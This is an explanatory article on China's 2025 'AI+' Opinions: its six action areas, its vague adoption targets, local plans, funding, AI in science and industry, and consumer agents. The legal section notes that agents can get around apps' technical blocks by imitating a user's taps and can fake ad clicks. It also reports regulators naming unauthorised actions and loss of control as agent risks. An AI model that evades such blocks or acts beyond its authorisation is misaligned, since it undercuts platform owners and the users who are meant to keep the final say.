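# The six key action areas of China's 2025 "AI+" Opinions

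## What the Opinions are, what they aim for and how they take effect

The Opinions on Deepening the Implementation of the "Artificial Intelligence+" Initiative are a policy directive from the State Council, China's cabinet, on how the country should bring AI into research, business, public services and government between 2025 and 2035. "AI+", also written "AI Plus", is short for "AI plus a sector", so AI+ manufacturing means AI in factories and AI+ healthcare means AI in hospitals and clinics. The State Council finalised the text on 21 August 2025, as Document No. 11 of that year, and published it on 26 August. The Opinions are not a statute and have no budget attached. The State Council addressed them to ministries and provincial governments and left those bodies to work out the tasks, deadlines and money.

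### From Internet+ to AI+

The "AI+" formula copies "Internet+", a 2015 campaign that moved shops, restaurants, taxis and some public services onto online platforms. A national AI plan followed in 2017. In *China's Big AI Diffusion Plan is Here. Will it Work?*, Matt Sheehan credits both with a real effect. He studies Chinese AI policy at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, an American think tank, and talked with entrepreneurs, investors and students during both campaigns. A wave of internet start-ups followed "Internet+", and a surge of AI companies and academic research followed the 2017 plan. Sheehan adds that nobody can fully separate the effect of such a policy from existing momentum, and that officials sometimes use one to claim credit for what was happening anyway.

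AI+ began in March 2024, when Premier Li Qiang called for an AI+ initiative in the government work report. The Central Economic Work Conference, the annual meeting at which the leadership sets economic priorities, took the phrase up again in December 2024. Scott Singer (2025), in *China Wants to Integrate AI Into 90 Percent of Its Economy*, mistakenly dates the launch to that conference. Until August 2025, AI+ was mostly a slogan with little detail. According to Sheehan, the National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC), the economic planning agency, drafted the Opinions, and the State Council then issued them under its own name.

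### Structure and goals

The core of the text is six action areas. In each, the State Council directs ministries and local governments to do several things:

- Science and technology: build large scientific models and open datasets, shorten the path from laboratory to product, and bring AI into the methods of philosophy and the social sciences.
- Industrial development: put AI to work in factories, farms and services, and foster companies that build their whole business around it.
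- Consumption: develop AI assistants and other services for consumers, along with "intelligent terminals", meaning devices with built-in AI such as phones, computers, cars, robots, home appliances and wearables.
- People's livelihoods: use AI in jobs, teaching, health care, culture and the care of children, old people and people with disabilities, and limit the damage to employment.
- Governance capacity: use AI in city management, government services, public safety and environmental monitoring.
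- Global cooperation: share AI with other countries, above all in the Global South, and support the United Nations as the main channel for governing it.

Eight supporting clauses follow, covering models, data, computing power, the environment for applications, open-source software, talent, law and funding, and safety. The clause on applications provides for national "pilot bases", facilities where an industry can test and standardise AI applications before wide use. The closing part makes the NDRC responsible for coordination and requires every region and department to adapt the Opinions to its own circumstances.

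Artificial general intelligence, a machine that matches people at all kinds of tasks, is not part of the Opinions' reasoning. Sheehan reads the emphasis on present-day applications as a sign of the Party's priorities, but acknowledges that other analysts suspect it is meant to hide a more ambitious programme.

The goals come in three steps. The English wording follows the translation of the State Council's *Deepening the Implementation of the "Artificial Intelligence+" Initiative* (2025) by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, with one phrase restored from the Chinese.

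- By 2027, China is to "take the lead" in the broad and deep integration of AI with the six areas. The penetration rate of new-generation intelligent terminals, agents and other applications is to exceed 70%. (An agent is an AI system that carries out tasks of several steps for a user or an organisation.) The core industries of the "intelligent economy" are to be growing rapidly, AI is to have a much larger role in public governance, and the system for open cooperation is to keep improving.
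- By 2030, AI is to "comprehensively" support high-quality development, and the same penetration rate is to exceed 90%. The intelligent economy is to be a major source of growth, with the technology and its benefits widely shared.
- By 2035, China is to have fully entered a new stage of intelligent economy and intelligent society, in support of the older goal of "basically realizing socialist modernization" by that year.

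### Seventy per cent of what?

The only numerical targets are 70% for 2027 and 90% for 2030, and nobody outside the government can check them. The Chinese original, 国务院 (2025), calls the measure 新一代智能终端、智能体等应用普及率, roughly "the penetration rate of new-generation intelligent terminals, agents and other applications", but gives no denominator. The rate could be a share of people, households, companies, devices sold or devices in use. It also combines devices with software. A phone belongs to one person, while an agent may serve a whole company, so a single percentage would need a rule for counting them together. The English translation adds slightly to the confusion by using "penetration rate" for 2027 and "adoption rate" for 2030, where the Chinese uses the same term for both.

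Specialists interpret the target differently. Singer takes it as 90% of "wide swaths" of the economy. Sheehan asked people, including some Chinese people with a background in law or policy, whether the rates applied to the six areas or to the economy as a whole. Their answers varied, and most added that the text isn't clear. Sheehan himself thinks the targets are close to impossible to reach, and that their vagueness shows them to be "more gestural than actual".

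Figures from the second half of 2026 illustrate the difficulty. Xinhua's *China's AI evolving fast from pilot to application* (2026) gives the NDRC's figure for "key industries". *我国生成式人工智能用户规模突破7亿人！最新报告发布* (2026), from the state broadcaster's 央视新闻, summarises a survey report released in September by the China Internet Network Information Center (CNNIC), the state body that counts internet users. The manufacturing figure comes from *数智浪潮重塑千行百业* (2026) in the state newspaper Economic Daily (经济日报). "Larger manufacturers" in the table are those above the official size threshold of 20 million yuan in annual revenue.

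| Reported rate | Share of what | Source |
|---|---|---|
| over 80% | "key industries", with no definition of the industries or of use | NDRC, in Xinhua |
| over 50% | people who use generative AI (more than 700 million) | CNNIC, in 央视新闻 |
| 38.7% | internet users who bought a smart device online in the past six months | CNNIC, in 央视新闻 |
| 34.2% | key applications of AI at larger manufacturers, first half of 2026 | 经济日报 |
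| over 30% | larger manufacturers that use AI at all | 经济日报 |
| 10.6% | larger manufacturers that use large AI models | 经济日报 |

China passed the 2027 target in the first row more than a year early. It is up to 20 points short of the target in the second row and not yet halfway to those in the manufacturing rows. The NDRC's 80% can hardly be a share of companies, since manufacturing is surely a key industry and only about three in ten of the larger manufacturers use AI. It is more likely the share of industries, or of lines of business within them, where at least one company has started using AI.

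Nothing in the Opinions supports reading the target as 70% of the population using AI by 2027. Readers who know CNNIC's figure could easily make that mistake, because CNNIC uses the same word, 普及率, for the share of people who use AI. That share is half, based on 700 million users in a population of 1.4 billion. The user count is itself an estimate, as 王 (2026) makes clear in *我国生成式人工智能用户规模突破7亿人*, a report for the Xinhua news agency. No row in the table measures the combined spread of intelligent terminals and agents, which is nominally what the target covers.

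### Call and response

The target may still be effective even if it can't be measured. Sheehan describes plans of this type as "call and response". The top leadership calls by announcing that a technology is a priority, setting a grand goal and listing many things that might help. Ministries, local officials, companies, universities and investors respond with whatever they have available. Officials who act can expect better performance marks and faster promotion, and companies go where they expect subsidies and favourable rules. The nearest American equivalent would be an executive order, but these plans are vaguer and far more people try to act on them.

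Responses to the 2017 plan varied widely. A police branch in Beijing spent 2.75 million yuan on software that tracks people through security cameras. A university in Shandong opened a research centre for medical and marine AI. A development zone in Nanjing put 8 billion yuan into a venture fund and offered 5 million yuan in research subsidies to each company that moved in. Sheehan thinks many such projects were plainly wasteful individually, but that together they could still be worthwhile if the technology was useful in enough places.

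Ministries began issuing plans to implement the Opinions within weeks of their release in 2025, starting with energy. Later plans included *Implementation Opinions on the "AI + Manufacturing" Special Initiative* (2026), which the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology (MIIT) issued with seven other bodies. Provinces and cities also wrote plans that turn the Opinions into local tasks and numerical targets. Anhui province repeated the national targets of 70% for 2027 and 90% for 2030, while Chongqing, a south-western municipality of more than 30 million people, went further.

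The general office of Chongqing's city government (重庆市人民政府办公厅) issued the city's first response to the Opinions, the action plan *重庆市推动“人工智能+”行动方案*, on 13 December 2025. The plan divides the same six areas, slightly renamed, into 15 tasks and names the bureaus responsible for each. The executive vice-mayor convenes the coordinating group, and the city's development and reform commission runs the group's office, much as the NDRC does nationally. Chongqing's target penetration rate is over 70% for 2026, a year earlier than nationally, and over 80% for 2027, ten points above the national target.

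Some of the measures cost the city little. When Chongqing assesses the managers of state-owned companies, it will count AI spending booked as research as profit, so that investing in AI no longer counts against them. It also encourages universities to consider counting teachers' open-source work towards promotion, an idea taken from the Opinions. The published version, which omits parts of the original, gives little detail on funding. The city will "actively seek" national funds and have its finance bureau coordinate spending, but the published text gives no total.

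Seven months later, in July 2026, 重庆市人民政府 published a longer plan for 2026 to 2030, *重庆市“十五五”人工智能发展规划* (2026). It repeats the national goal of a 90% penetration rate for 2030 and has a table of 13 indicators, with a column for the city's 2025 figures. The column gives figures for computing power and the number of AI companies, but only a dash for the penetration rate, which Chongqing had promised to raise above 70% by the end of 2026. The plan doesn't define the rate either, and the table classes it as "anticipatory", which in Chinese planning means a forecast that nobody has to meet. The binding indicators concern illegal content in training data and the quality of what models generate.

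The column was already blank in the consultation draft, 重庆市发展和改革委员会's *重庆市“十五五”“人工智能+”发展规划*, so the gap wasn't an oversight in the final edit. The draft's one hard number about devices is that Chongqing made 10.6 million AI computers, 19.4% of output. But a share of production is weak evidence of what residents and companies use, since most computers leave the city that makes them. The baselines that Chongqing did publish also changed between the two versions. The number of AI companies in 2025 went from 89 to 392, and the number of high-quality datasets from 340 to 85, presumably because officials changed what they counted. The final plan commits the city to building a monitoring system for key AI indicators, in line with national arrangements. Until that system exists, the 70% figure works as a signal of ambition to the bureaus and districts below, roughly as Sheehan's account would predict.

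### The dispute over money

In September 2025, both Sheehan and Singer doubted that China had enough money in the right places to respond to the Opinions. Sheehan began with local governments, which had funded much of the earlier campaigns through land sales. Those sales had collapsed with the housing market. Fiscal revenue had fallen from about 25% of GDP in 2015 to a projected 19% in 2025, according to the Rhodium Group, a research firm. Some local governments were not paying employees and contractors. Without money for subsidies, purchases and trials, Sheehan wrote, there would be plenty of exhortation but no new incentives.

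Private investment also looked weak. By the count Sheehan used, investment in Chinese AI companies peaked in 2021 at 974 deals worth about $25 billion and fell to 510 deals worth $8.6 billion in 2024. In the first eight months of 2025 it came to $5.7 billion, against roughly $100 billion in the rest of the world. He argued that the erratic treatment of private companies between 2018 and 2023 had damaged trust, and that a change of tone could not quickly repair it. Singer, using a different count, reported that funding for AI start-ups fell by nearly half in early 2025 and that the second quarter was the weakest in a decade. He argued that mobile payments and food delivery already worked when investors put large sums into them, whereas an AI system needs months or years of development to fit a hospital's routines, which is longer than impatient investors will wait. Sheehan also thought it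 was much harder to fit AI into a factory than a payment app into a restaurant.

Sheehan also gave reasons for optimism. Beijing, Shanghai, Shenzhen and the rest of Guangdong, where AI+ would start, were in better financial shape than most places. Investors had stayed away for temporary reasons, such as the crackdown on technology companies and the pandemic, and a rising stock market gave them a way to cash out. The Opinions served as what he called "policy as permission" by giving officials political cover to experiment, which costs nothing. They might also encourage judges to let AI companies train on copyrighted works. Even so, he remained pessimistic. He argued that such documents have most of their effect in the first two years or so, and that if China did spread AI widely over the next decade, the reasons would be an economic recovery, cheaper technology and the persistence of Chinese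 entrepreneurs.

The pessimists have turned out to be wrong about private capital, at least about the total. CNNIC counted 1,255 AI investment deals in the first half of 2026, worth about 250 billion yuan (some $36 billion). That is 78% of the number of deals in all of 2025 and 182% of their value. These percentages imply around 1,600 deals worth 137 billion yuan in 2025, so the average deal more than doubled, from about 85 million yuan to about 200 million. CNNIC evidently counts more widely than Sheehan's source did, so comparing its figures with the 2021 peak would be unsafe, but investment is clearly rising. It is unclear whether the Opinions contributed, since investors had other reasons to buy into Chinese AI by then. Larger deals also don't necessarily reach the small specialist firms that Sheehan thought would have to handle integration.

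The central government also has money in the field. MIIT's measures include a national AI industry investment fund of 60 billion yuan, according to 一财网's *深化拓展“人工智能+”，国常会最新部署* (2026), a report by the business news outlet Yicai. In October 2026 the vice-minister Yu Xiaohui said that the fund should draw in private capital. The fund equals about a quarter of what investors put into Chinese AI in six months, so it is useful but no longer decisive. Its name suggests that it is meant for the AI industry, in which case it does not directly help a county hospital or a city bureau that cannot afford AI products. The worry about local budgets therefore remains. It is consistent with Chongqing's hope for national funds and with the Yicai report's figure that nearly half of AI+ applications are still at the pilot stage.

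### The review of October 2026

On 16 October 2026, less than fourteen months after the Opinions appeared, Li Qiang chaired a State Council meeting that heard a report on the progress of AI+. The official account, 新华社's *李强主持召开国务院常务会议* (2026), is a list of directions. The State Council wants practical use to drive technical innovation, with the "real economy" of factories, farms and physical services first. It asked for better algorithms, more high-quality data, closer coordination of computing power and electricity planning, joint research by suppliers and users of AI, and more testing before wide release. Ministries are to assess risks sector by sector. The account gives no adoption rate and does not indicate whether the country is on course for 70%.

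The NDRC described some next steps at a press conference on 3 November, which 魏 and 邹 (2026) covered for Xinhua in *深化拓展“人工智能+”行动 推动海洋经济高质量发展*. Wang Ruomeng, a deputy director of the NDRC's department for innovation and high technology, said that new application projects would start with mining, work at height and disaster relief, where AI can address existing problems in those industries. The NDRC will also keep building pilot bases, add detail to the sector plans and write a guide that classifies the situations in which AI can be used.

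## AI in scientific research and in industry

The State Council puts research first among the six areas and gives three directives for it. The first is to speed up major discoveries, the step "from zero to one". To do this, it calls for large scientific models, AI in research facilities and high-quality shared datasets. A large scientific model learns from text and from measurements such as spectra or molecular structures. Laboratories record these measurements in different formats, so someone has to clean and label them before training a model on them.

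The second directive concerns the path "from 1 to N", from one result that works to products in wide use. It calls for research, engineering and product launches to proceed together, and for user demand to guide research. The State Council names three fields: biomanufacturing (using living cells to make chemicals or drugs), quantum technology, and 6G (the next generation of mobile networks). *AI+科学技术让发现提速、转化提效、方法可证* (2025), an overview of the directives in the journal 科技导报, describes an early example in which the Shanghai AI Laboratory and its partners arranged 2,024 qubits, the basic units of a quantum computer, without gaps in 60 milliseconds. The journal reported this within weeks of the Opinions, so the work illustrates the goal but was not caused by the policy.

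The third directive covers philosophy and the social sciences. Scholars are to work with AI, try out new ways of organising research, study how AI affects human judgement and ethics, and develop a theory of "AI for good".

### Panshi and the research loop

The best-known Chinese scientific model is Panshi ("bedrock"), or ScienceOne in English, from the Chinese Academy of Sciences. By 2025 the academy had connected it to 90 petabytes of scientific data (a petabyte is a million gigabytes), 170 million papers and more than 300 computing tools, according to 科技导报. The academy designed it to support a whole cycle of research. Suppose a chemist wants a catalyst that works at a lower temperature. The cycle would run roughly like this:

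1. Hypothesis: the model searches papers and data and proposes adding a small amount of a second metal.
2. Plan: it lists possible compositions and the calculations and tests that each one needs.
3. Simulation: it runs computing tools to estimate how stable and active each candidate is, and drops most of them.
4. Experiment: the laboratory makes the remaining candidates and measures how they perform.
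5. Regularity: the model compares the measurements with its predictions, looks for a pattern, such as a best ratio of the two metals, and starts the next round from there.

Four of these steps take place on a computer. The experiment needs materials, instruments and time, and it usually determines how long the cycle takes. Chinese planners therefore put much of their hope in "autonomous laboratories", where robots carry out the experiments and return the results to the model. Some unattended laboratories in Beijing are already taking shape, according to 京报网's *北京将打造全球科学智能创新中枢！最新实施方案* (2026), a report on the city's plans. The same report describes Bohr, a Beijing research platform with more than 4.5 million users, where scientists can operate over 1,800 kinds of instruments by typing instructions in ordinary language.

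The academy launched a larger family of models, ScienceOne 100, on 28 April 2026. *China rolls out AI system to speed scientific research* (Li, 2026) gives the Beijing Spectrometer as an example. This particle detector has produced vast amounts of data over 16 years, and its operators are now handing more of the work to AI agents. The published figures for Panshi cover the resources available to researchers but don't include a count of discoveries.

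### A national call and two local plans

The central government is also funding scientific agents. *新一代人工智能国家科技重大专项2026年度第一批公开项目申报指南*, a call for proposals from the office of the national major project on new-generation AI, offers support for up to 18 two-year agent projects in nine fields, including chemistry, drug development, high-energy physics, and crop and livestock breeding. Each agent must complete at least 95% of its tasks successfully, raise research efficiency by at least 200% over traditional methods, attract 30,000 research users and contribute to five "scientific breakthroughs".

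If the office fills all 18 places and every team succeeds, China will have 90 breakthroughs in two years from this one line of funding. The call does not define a breakthrough or explain how to measure efficiency, so teams and their assessors will have wide discretion in interpreting both. Applicants must also bring at least four yuan of other money for every yuan from the state, which favours institutes with rich partners when many local governments are short of cash.

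Ten of the call's other projects, one per discipline, will build tools and datasets. Up to ten more will collect data from major research facilities, each gathering at least one petabyte a year. Three competing teams will work on scientific "hallucinations": invented facts, false citations, and experiments that look sensible but that nobody could carry out. Their tools must catch at least 90% of false citations, but need to lower the average hallucination rate by only 15%.

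Beijing and Guangdong both issued plans for AI in research in June 2026. Guangdong's plan runs to 2030 and has 19 tasks in seven fields. By 2027, the province aims to produce at least 10 landmark results, 5 field-specific foundation models, 30 demonstrations in research and 10 in industry, and to serve 150 institutions and companies (钟, *广东印发AI赋能科研省级专项方案 打造全球人工智能赋能科学研究前沿阵地*, 2026). The 2030 targets are 20 major results "with international influence" and 30 industrial demonstrations (中山网, *广东瞄准“人工智能+科研”赛道*, 2026).

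One of Guangdong's seven fields is philosophy and social science, which makes the province a useful test of the third directive. The plan mentions using AI to find patterns in society, but it contains little about philosophy and mainly emphasizes think tanks, "digital supervision" and better decisions by officials.

Beijing's municipal plan for AI-empowered scientific research covers 2026 to 2028 and contains 18 tasks. Beijing Municipal Government's *Interpretation of Implementation Plan of Beijing for Accelerating AI-Empowered Scientific Research (2026–2028)* (2026) lists six priority fields, from high-energy physics to breeding, with none in the social sciences. This summary has no numerical targets for results. The consultation draft of an earlier plan, 北京市科委's *北京市加快人工智能赋能的科学研究高质量发展行动计划（2025-2027年）*, included targets of services for at least 100 institutions and companies and at least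 eight model applications by 2027.

The city of Beijing will write a construction standard for autonomous laboratories and support their builders with innovation vouchers and local government special bonds, 鲍 (2026) reported in *北京力争到2028年建成全球科学智能创新中枢*. Local governments normally repay such bonds from a project's own revenue, so a laboratory funded this way would need paying users. This requirement suits laboratories for drug testing or battery materials better than those for particle physics.

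### The verification bottleneck

Speakers at a conference on AI for science in Beijing on 21 and 22 August 2026 questioned the assumption behind all these plans that more AI will mean more discoveries. Li Guojie, a computer scientist at the Chinese Academy of Engineering, warned that AI produces huge numbers of plausible hypotheses, most of which nobody can verify, and that laboratories waste resources on poor candidates. *从“工具”到“搭档” AI应怎样助力科研* (2026), 新华社's report on the conference, cites the example of Google DeepMind, which predicted 2.2 million new crystals, of which 380,000 were stable. Experiments had confirmed less than 0.2% of the predictions.

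The percentage almost certainly comes from DeepMind's own paper, *Scaling deep learning for materials discovery* (Merchant, Batzner, Schoenholz and colleagues, 2023), which reported that other researchers had independently made 736 of the stable crystals. That is 0.19% of 380,000, or 0.03% of the full 2.2 million. The figure is old and counts overlaps with other people's work, so it does not mean that DeepMind tested 380,000 crystals and 99.8% of them failed. It shows that far more crystals had been predicted than tested by 2023, but not how many of them a laboratory could make.

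Medicine has a similar problem. AI can cut the search for a candidate drug from years to months, but the candidate still has to go through trials in patients. 新华社 cites a Boston Consulting Group report that companies had invested tens of billions of dollars in AI drug development without getting a drug approved. Testing slows research much less where a computer can check the answer. According to the same article, AI is far more efficient than people at scientific tasks that can be formally stated and verified.

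Sheehan argued in 2025 that the effect of AI+ on science depends on what is holding research back. Panshi and the national call should help a lot if scientists lack ideas or computing time, but if they lack laboratory capacity, more hypotheses will lengthen the queue for experiments. Autonomous laboratories are a sensible response in chemistry and materials, where robots can repeat many small tests, but they can do little to shorten clinical trials, which take years. E Weinan, a mathematician at Peking University, argued at the conference that better research tools won't be enough to get results into industry and that China also has to change how it evaluates and organises research.

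AI may also narrow what scientists study. Hao, Xu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence tools expand scientists' impact but contract science's focus*, used a language model to identify AI-assisted work among 41.3 million papers in the natural sciences. Scientists who used AI published 3.02 times as many papers as those who did not, received 4.84 times as many citations and became project leaders 1.37 years earlier. But AI use was associated with a 4.63% narrower range of topics and 22% less engagement by scientists with one another's work. The career differences may arise partly because ambitious, well-funded scientists adopt new tools first. This is a weaker explanation for the narrowing, which Hao and colleagues attribute to AI drawing researchers towards subjects that already have plenty of data.

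Building datasets may be the most valuable part of the Chinese programme, because new datasets could make AI useful in subjects where it currently helps little. That depends on which data the teams collect, and the easiest way to meet a target of one petabyte a year is to collect data in fields where they are already abundant.

### Four directives for industry

In industry, the State Council first calls for existing companies to build AI into their strategy, organisation and processes, and for new "AI-native" companies to base their whole way of working on it. For example, an AI-native translation agency might have AI agents translate, check and deliver the text, with a few people handling complaints and difficult cases, rather than just buying AI software for its translators.

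The next directive covers every stage of production, from design and trial runs to manufacturing, service and daily operations. It includes staff training, better industrial software and closer coordination of supply chains. It also calls for industries to record their experts' knowledge in a reusable form. This is important in factories, where often only a machine's longtime operator knows the right setting for it.

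For agriculture, the State Council lists AI-assisted breeding, smart machinery, drones, robots and help managing risks. Guangdong's agriculture department (广东省农业农村厅) has begun with a survey, *关于征集农业AI基础能力与智能体研发需求的通知*. It asks local bureaus and other organisations which AI agents they need for farming, and suggests agents that recognise rice diseases or growth stages. All the agents are to share standard interfaces for perception, reasoning and output, so that a county could combine products from different suppliers.

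The State Council wants services to move from internet platforms to AI agents and intelligent devices, with work split between machines and people. The sectors it names include software, finance, law, transport, logistics and trade. Planning is most advanced for software, which has its own national plan.

### Targets for manufacturing, energy and software

The NDRC and the National Energy Administration completed the first plan, for energy, on 4 September 2025 (*Implementation Opinions of the National Development and Reform Commission*, 2025). The manufacturing plan followed in January 2026, and MIIT's software plan, *“人工智能+软件”专项行动实施方案* (2026), followed in September.

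| Sector | Deadline | Main numerical targets |
|---|---|---|
| Energy (NDRC) | 2027 | at least 5 specialised large models in deep use; at least 10 demonstration projects; 100 typical applications explored; 100 technical standards |
| Manufacturing (MIIT) | 2027 | 3 to 5 general-purpose large models in deep use; 1,000 industrial agents; 100 datasets; 500 typical applications in wide use; 1,000 benchmark companies |
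| Software (MIIT) | 2028 | AI programming tools in use at 20,000 larger software companies; 100 upgrade projects; 100 benchmark applications of agents; at least 5 open-source projects |

The energy plan is the most concrete about what AI should do. One application is forecasting the output of wind and solar farms. A model learns how a site's output varies with the weather, then uses the weather forecast to predict how much power the site will supply. Grid operators can then decide how much other generation or storage they need. Other applications include finding faults in equipment before it breaks down and replacing people in dangerous mining work.

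Most of the targets are for numbers of things that officials can produce or select, such as models, agents, datasets and model companies. None of the headline numbers measures output per worker, defects, accidents or energy saved. The target of 20,000 software companies comes closest to measuring use, although a company could presumably qualify by giving a few programmers a new tool.

Such counts may mean little. There is no fixed definition of a dataset, for example, so a ministry can meet a dataset target by deciding what counts as one. The national manufacturing target is 100 datasets by 2027, while Beijing alone plans 100 industrial datasets by 2028, according to 路 (2026), *北京推动人工智能赋能工业互联网高质量发展*. Science and Technology Daily's *'AI+' Initiative Powers Intelligent Transformation* reported that state-owned companies under the central government had already gathered more than 1,000 in energy,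 transport, low-carbon development and finance by November 2026. As already noted, Chongqing's count of its own datasets changed sharply between two versions of one plan.

### From camera image to decision

Quality inspection is one of the most common uses of AI in factories, and MIIT specifically promotes machine vision for it. In a plant that makes metal parts, for example, experienced inspectors label several thousand pictures of parts as good, scratched, dented or cracked, and engineers train a model on them. Cameras then photograph each new part under fixed lighting, and the model scores how likely it is to be faulty. Parts that score below a threshold set by the factory continue down the line, and the rest go to a person or are scrapped. Inspectors' corrections become new training data.

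Setting the threshold is the hard part. If the plant makes 10,000 parts a day, 100 of them faulty, and the system catches 95 of those while wrongly flagging 2% of the good ones, it will flag 293 parts, of which 198 are good. A higher threshold would flag fewer good parts but miss more faulty ones. Missing five faulty parts a day hardly matters for plastic cups but could be unacceptable for brake parts, in which case the factory would keep paying its human inspectors.

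A more ambitious use is to let AI control the process itself. Baowu, the world's largest steelmaker, has an AI furnace controller that manages the mix of materials, the steelmaking, and the removal of steel and slag. Science and Technology Daily reported that Dai Xi, of the agency that supervises central state-owned companies, put the gain at tens of millions of yuan a year. That is a small saving for a company of Baowu's size.

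### Smart factories and stalled pilots

China has built more than 10,000 "advanced-level" smart factories, according to the NDRC's Wang Ruomeng in China Daily's *Use of AI to expand across industries* (2026). Wang said these factories widely use AI in quality inspection, production monitoring and fault diagnosis. "Advanced" is the second-lowest of four official grades, and the grades cover digital equipment in general as well as AI. China has roughly half a million industrial companies above the official size threshold, so factories at this level are a small minority.

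The national pilot bases are supposed to give companies shared computing power, models and data for their tests. By December 2026 there were more than 30, according to Xinhua. The agency's example, an industrial software base in Jinan, was still under construction. Inspur Yunzhou, the company building it, plans 20 demonstrations in design, production control and business management software.

MIIT took another approach in October 2026, when it published a list of more than 1,000 "high-value" uses of AI in 20 branches of industry. Wei Liang, vice-president of the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, said that such a use should meet a real business need, work within the limits of current technology and bring benefits that other companies can repeat. The list is twice as long as the manufacturing plan's target of 500 applications, but listing an application is much easier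 than getting companies to adopt it. According to the same Yicai report, nearly half of AI+ applications remain at the pilot stage, though the report does not give the source of this figure or the number of applications it covers.

The 10,000 factories are consistent with the stalled pilots because a strong company can install AI successfully without making it any easier for its neighbours, which have different machines and less money. According to China Daily, Yang Chao, a researcher at the State Council's Development Research Center, thinks the main obstacles in manufacturing are strict requirements for data and reliability, the variety of production settings, and cost, rather than the large models themselves.

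The metal parts plant would face all of them. A good factory produces few faulty parts, so it has few pictures of faults to learn from. A system that is right 98% of the time may still be too unreliable for a safety-critical part. When the plant changes its product, lighting or metal supplier, engineers may have to collect new pictures and retrain the model. The system's supplier can't sell the same product to another factory without adapting it, so each installation repeats much of the cost of the first. Software companies have less trouble with these problems because programmers everywhere use similar tools and can test AI-written code before releasing it.

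Better models may ease some of these problems, for instance by learning from fewer pictures. Pilot bases and common standards could lower the cost of each new installation, and MIIT encourages local governments to give companies vouchers for computing power and models. But the vouchers don't cover new cameras or the cost of stopping a production line to install them, and small manufacturers may find those costs the hardest to bear.

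## AI in consumption and in daily life

Consumers can take up AI faster than factories because most already own a device that runs it. The State Council gives two directives for consumption, one on services and one on products. In services, it wants apps that save time or provide companionship, and AI assistants that act as "new service entry points", the places where customers start looking. Someone who wants a flight now opens a travel app, but may in future ask the phone's assistant, whose maker will then influence which travel company gets the booking. The State Council also wants more "cognitive and emotional consumption". It doesn't define the term, which presumably means paying for knowledge or feelings, as with a tutoring app or a chatbot that serves as a friend.

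The directive on products calls for intelligent terminals, from cars to wearables, to work together. It also encourages companies to combine AI with drones, 3D printing and brain-computer interfaces. In October 2026 the Party's Central Committee and the State Council again called for faster use of connected cars, AI phones and computers, and humanoid robots, as Yicai reported.

China already subsidises some of these devices, though not for their AI, so phones without an agent also qualify. The 2026 national trade-in programme gives buyers 15% off, up to 500 yuan, on a phone, tablet, smartwatch or pair of smart glasses that costs no more than 6,000 yuan.

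AI services may add little to spending. The columnist Catherine Thorbecke, writing in the Taipei Times in late 2025, suggested that chatbots had spread quickly in China partly because the country lacked good search engines. Most chatbots are free, and fierce competition makes it hard to charge for them. An assistant that finds a traveller the same flight for less raises consumption only if the traveller spends the savings.

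### How an agent books a flight

Suppose a user tells a phone, "Book me a flight to Shanghai next week, budget 5,000 yuan." The table follows the steps in 虎嗅网's *正在形成的一套agent行动许可系统* (2026), an article on controlling agents, and adds a question that each step raises.

| Step | What the agent does | Question |
|---|---|---|
| Preparation | reads the calendar and the user's identity details | May it read the whole calendar or only next week? |
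| Search | opens travel apps and compares prices | Can an app refuse to let it in? |
| Choice | selects a flight | May it favour an airline that pays its maker? |
| Order | enters the booking system and submits the order | Do terms that the user never read bind the user? |
| Payment | calls a payment tool | Must the user confirm the amount? |
| Follow-up | updates the calendar and handles changes or refunds | Who pays if the date is wrong? |

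Yicai's *AI智能体的数据授权谁说了算* (2026), an opinion article on the law, describes three ways an AI agent can reach a travel app. The agent can use an interface that the app's owner has opened to outside software, exchange messages with the travel company's own agent, or read the screen and imitate a person's taps and typing. Only the last method works without the travel company's help, so it has caused the most conflict.

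On 1 September 2026 MIIT licensed the Nubia NaviX Ultra, a phone with ByteDance's Doubao assistant built in, for use on Chinese networks. 宁 (2026) reported in *你的AI助手要被App挡在门外？* that some platforms were already using technical measures to keep such assistants out. The legal dispute is about "dual authorisation", a rule that an agent needs permission from both the platform and the user. Chinese courts developed this rule from a general clause in the law against unfair competition, in individual cases about data access.

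Opponents of the rule argue that if a user may legally tap a button, it should also be legal for the user's agent to tap it. Agent makers would also have to get consent from the operators of thousands of apps, including competitors. At a Fudan University seminar that 宁 covered, the experts broadly agreed that the user's permission should be enough for everyday errands, but not necessarily for payments. Two lawyers there said that platforms cite security and fraud in public but are mainly protecting their business.

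Authorities abroad have also tended to favor outside AI services over the platforms that try to block them. In June 2026 the European Commission ordered Meta to let rival AI assistants back onto WhatsApp. In August a US appeals court lifted a preliminary injunction that Amazon had won against Perplexity, whose browser agent shops on Amazon for its users. The court reasoned that the user, not Perplexity, was accessing the site.

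The platforms still have grounds to object to agents, which can fake clicks on advertisements, strain anti-fraud systems and collect one person's data from dozens of apps. The 2025 revision of the unfair-competition law also forbids companies from obtaining another company's data by evading technical protections. The Yicai article presents the law as favourable to agents because it regulates conduct and does not require permission in advance. But an agent that gets around a platform's technical block may violate the law.

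Liability is also unsettled. One law scholar at the seminar proposed treating whatever an agent does on instruction as the user's own act, except where public safety or major personal or property interests are involved. Another objected that the exception was too vague for businesses to rely on. Under the proposed rule, the airline could hold the user to the ticket. The outcome would be less clear if the agent had misunderstood "next week", since the airline never saw the instruction. Chi Cheng, a lawyer, suggested leaving low-risk errands to agents, requiring separate confirmation for acts such as disposing of assets, and making agent companies keep complete logs.

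### The agents guidelines of May 2026

On 8 May 2026 the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), which regulates online content and generative AI, joined the NDRC and MIIT in issuing guidelines on AI agents. In the CAC's *Q&A on the Implementation Opinions on Standardized Application and Innovative Development* (2026), an official linked the guidelines to the 70% target for 2027 and named privacy leaks, unauthorised actions and loss of control as the main risks.

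The agencies encourage agents for online shopping, navigation, paying bills and office work, including tasks that run across several apps and devices. They also want robots that clean, deliver goods and eventually provide cheap housekeeping and care, according to Coinlive's translation. In return, Geopolitechs' *China's first policy framework for AI agents* explains, they want a clear division between three kinds of decision:

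- decisions that only the user may make;
- decisions that the agent may make with the user's authorisation;
- decisions that the agent may make by itself.

Users have the right to know what an agent decides by itself and keep the final say over those decisions. An agent may not exceed its authorisation. But the agencies have not specified which tasks belong in each of the three groups, so whether an agent may spend 4,900 yuan on a ticket without final confirmation from the user depends on later standards or on the companies.

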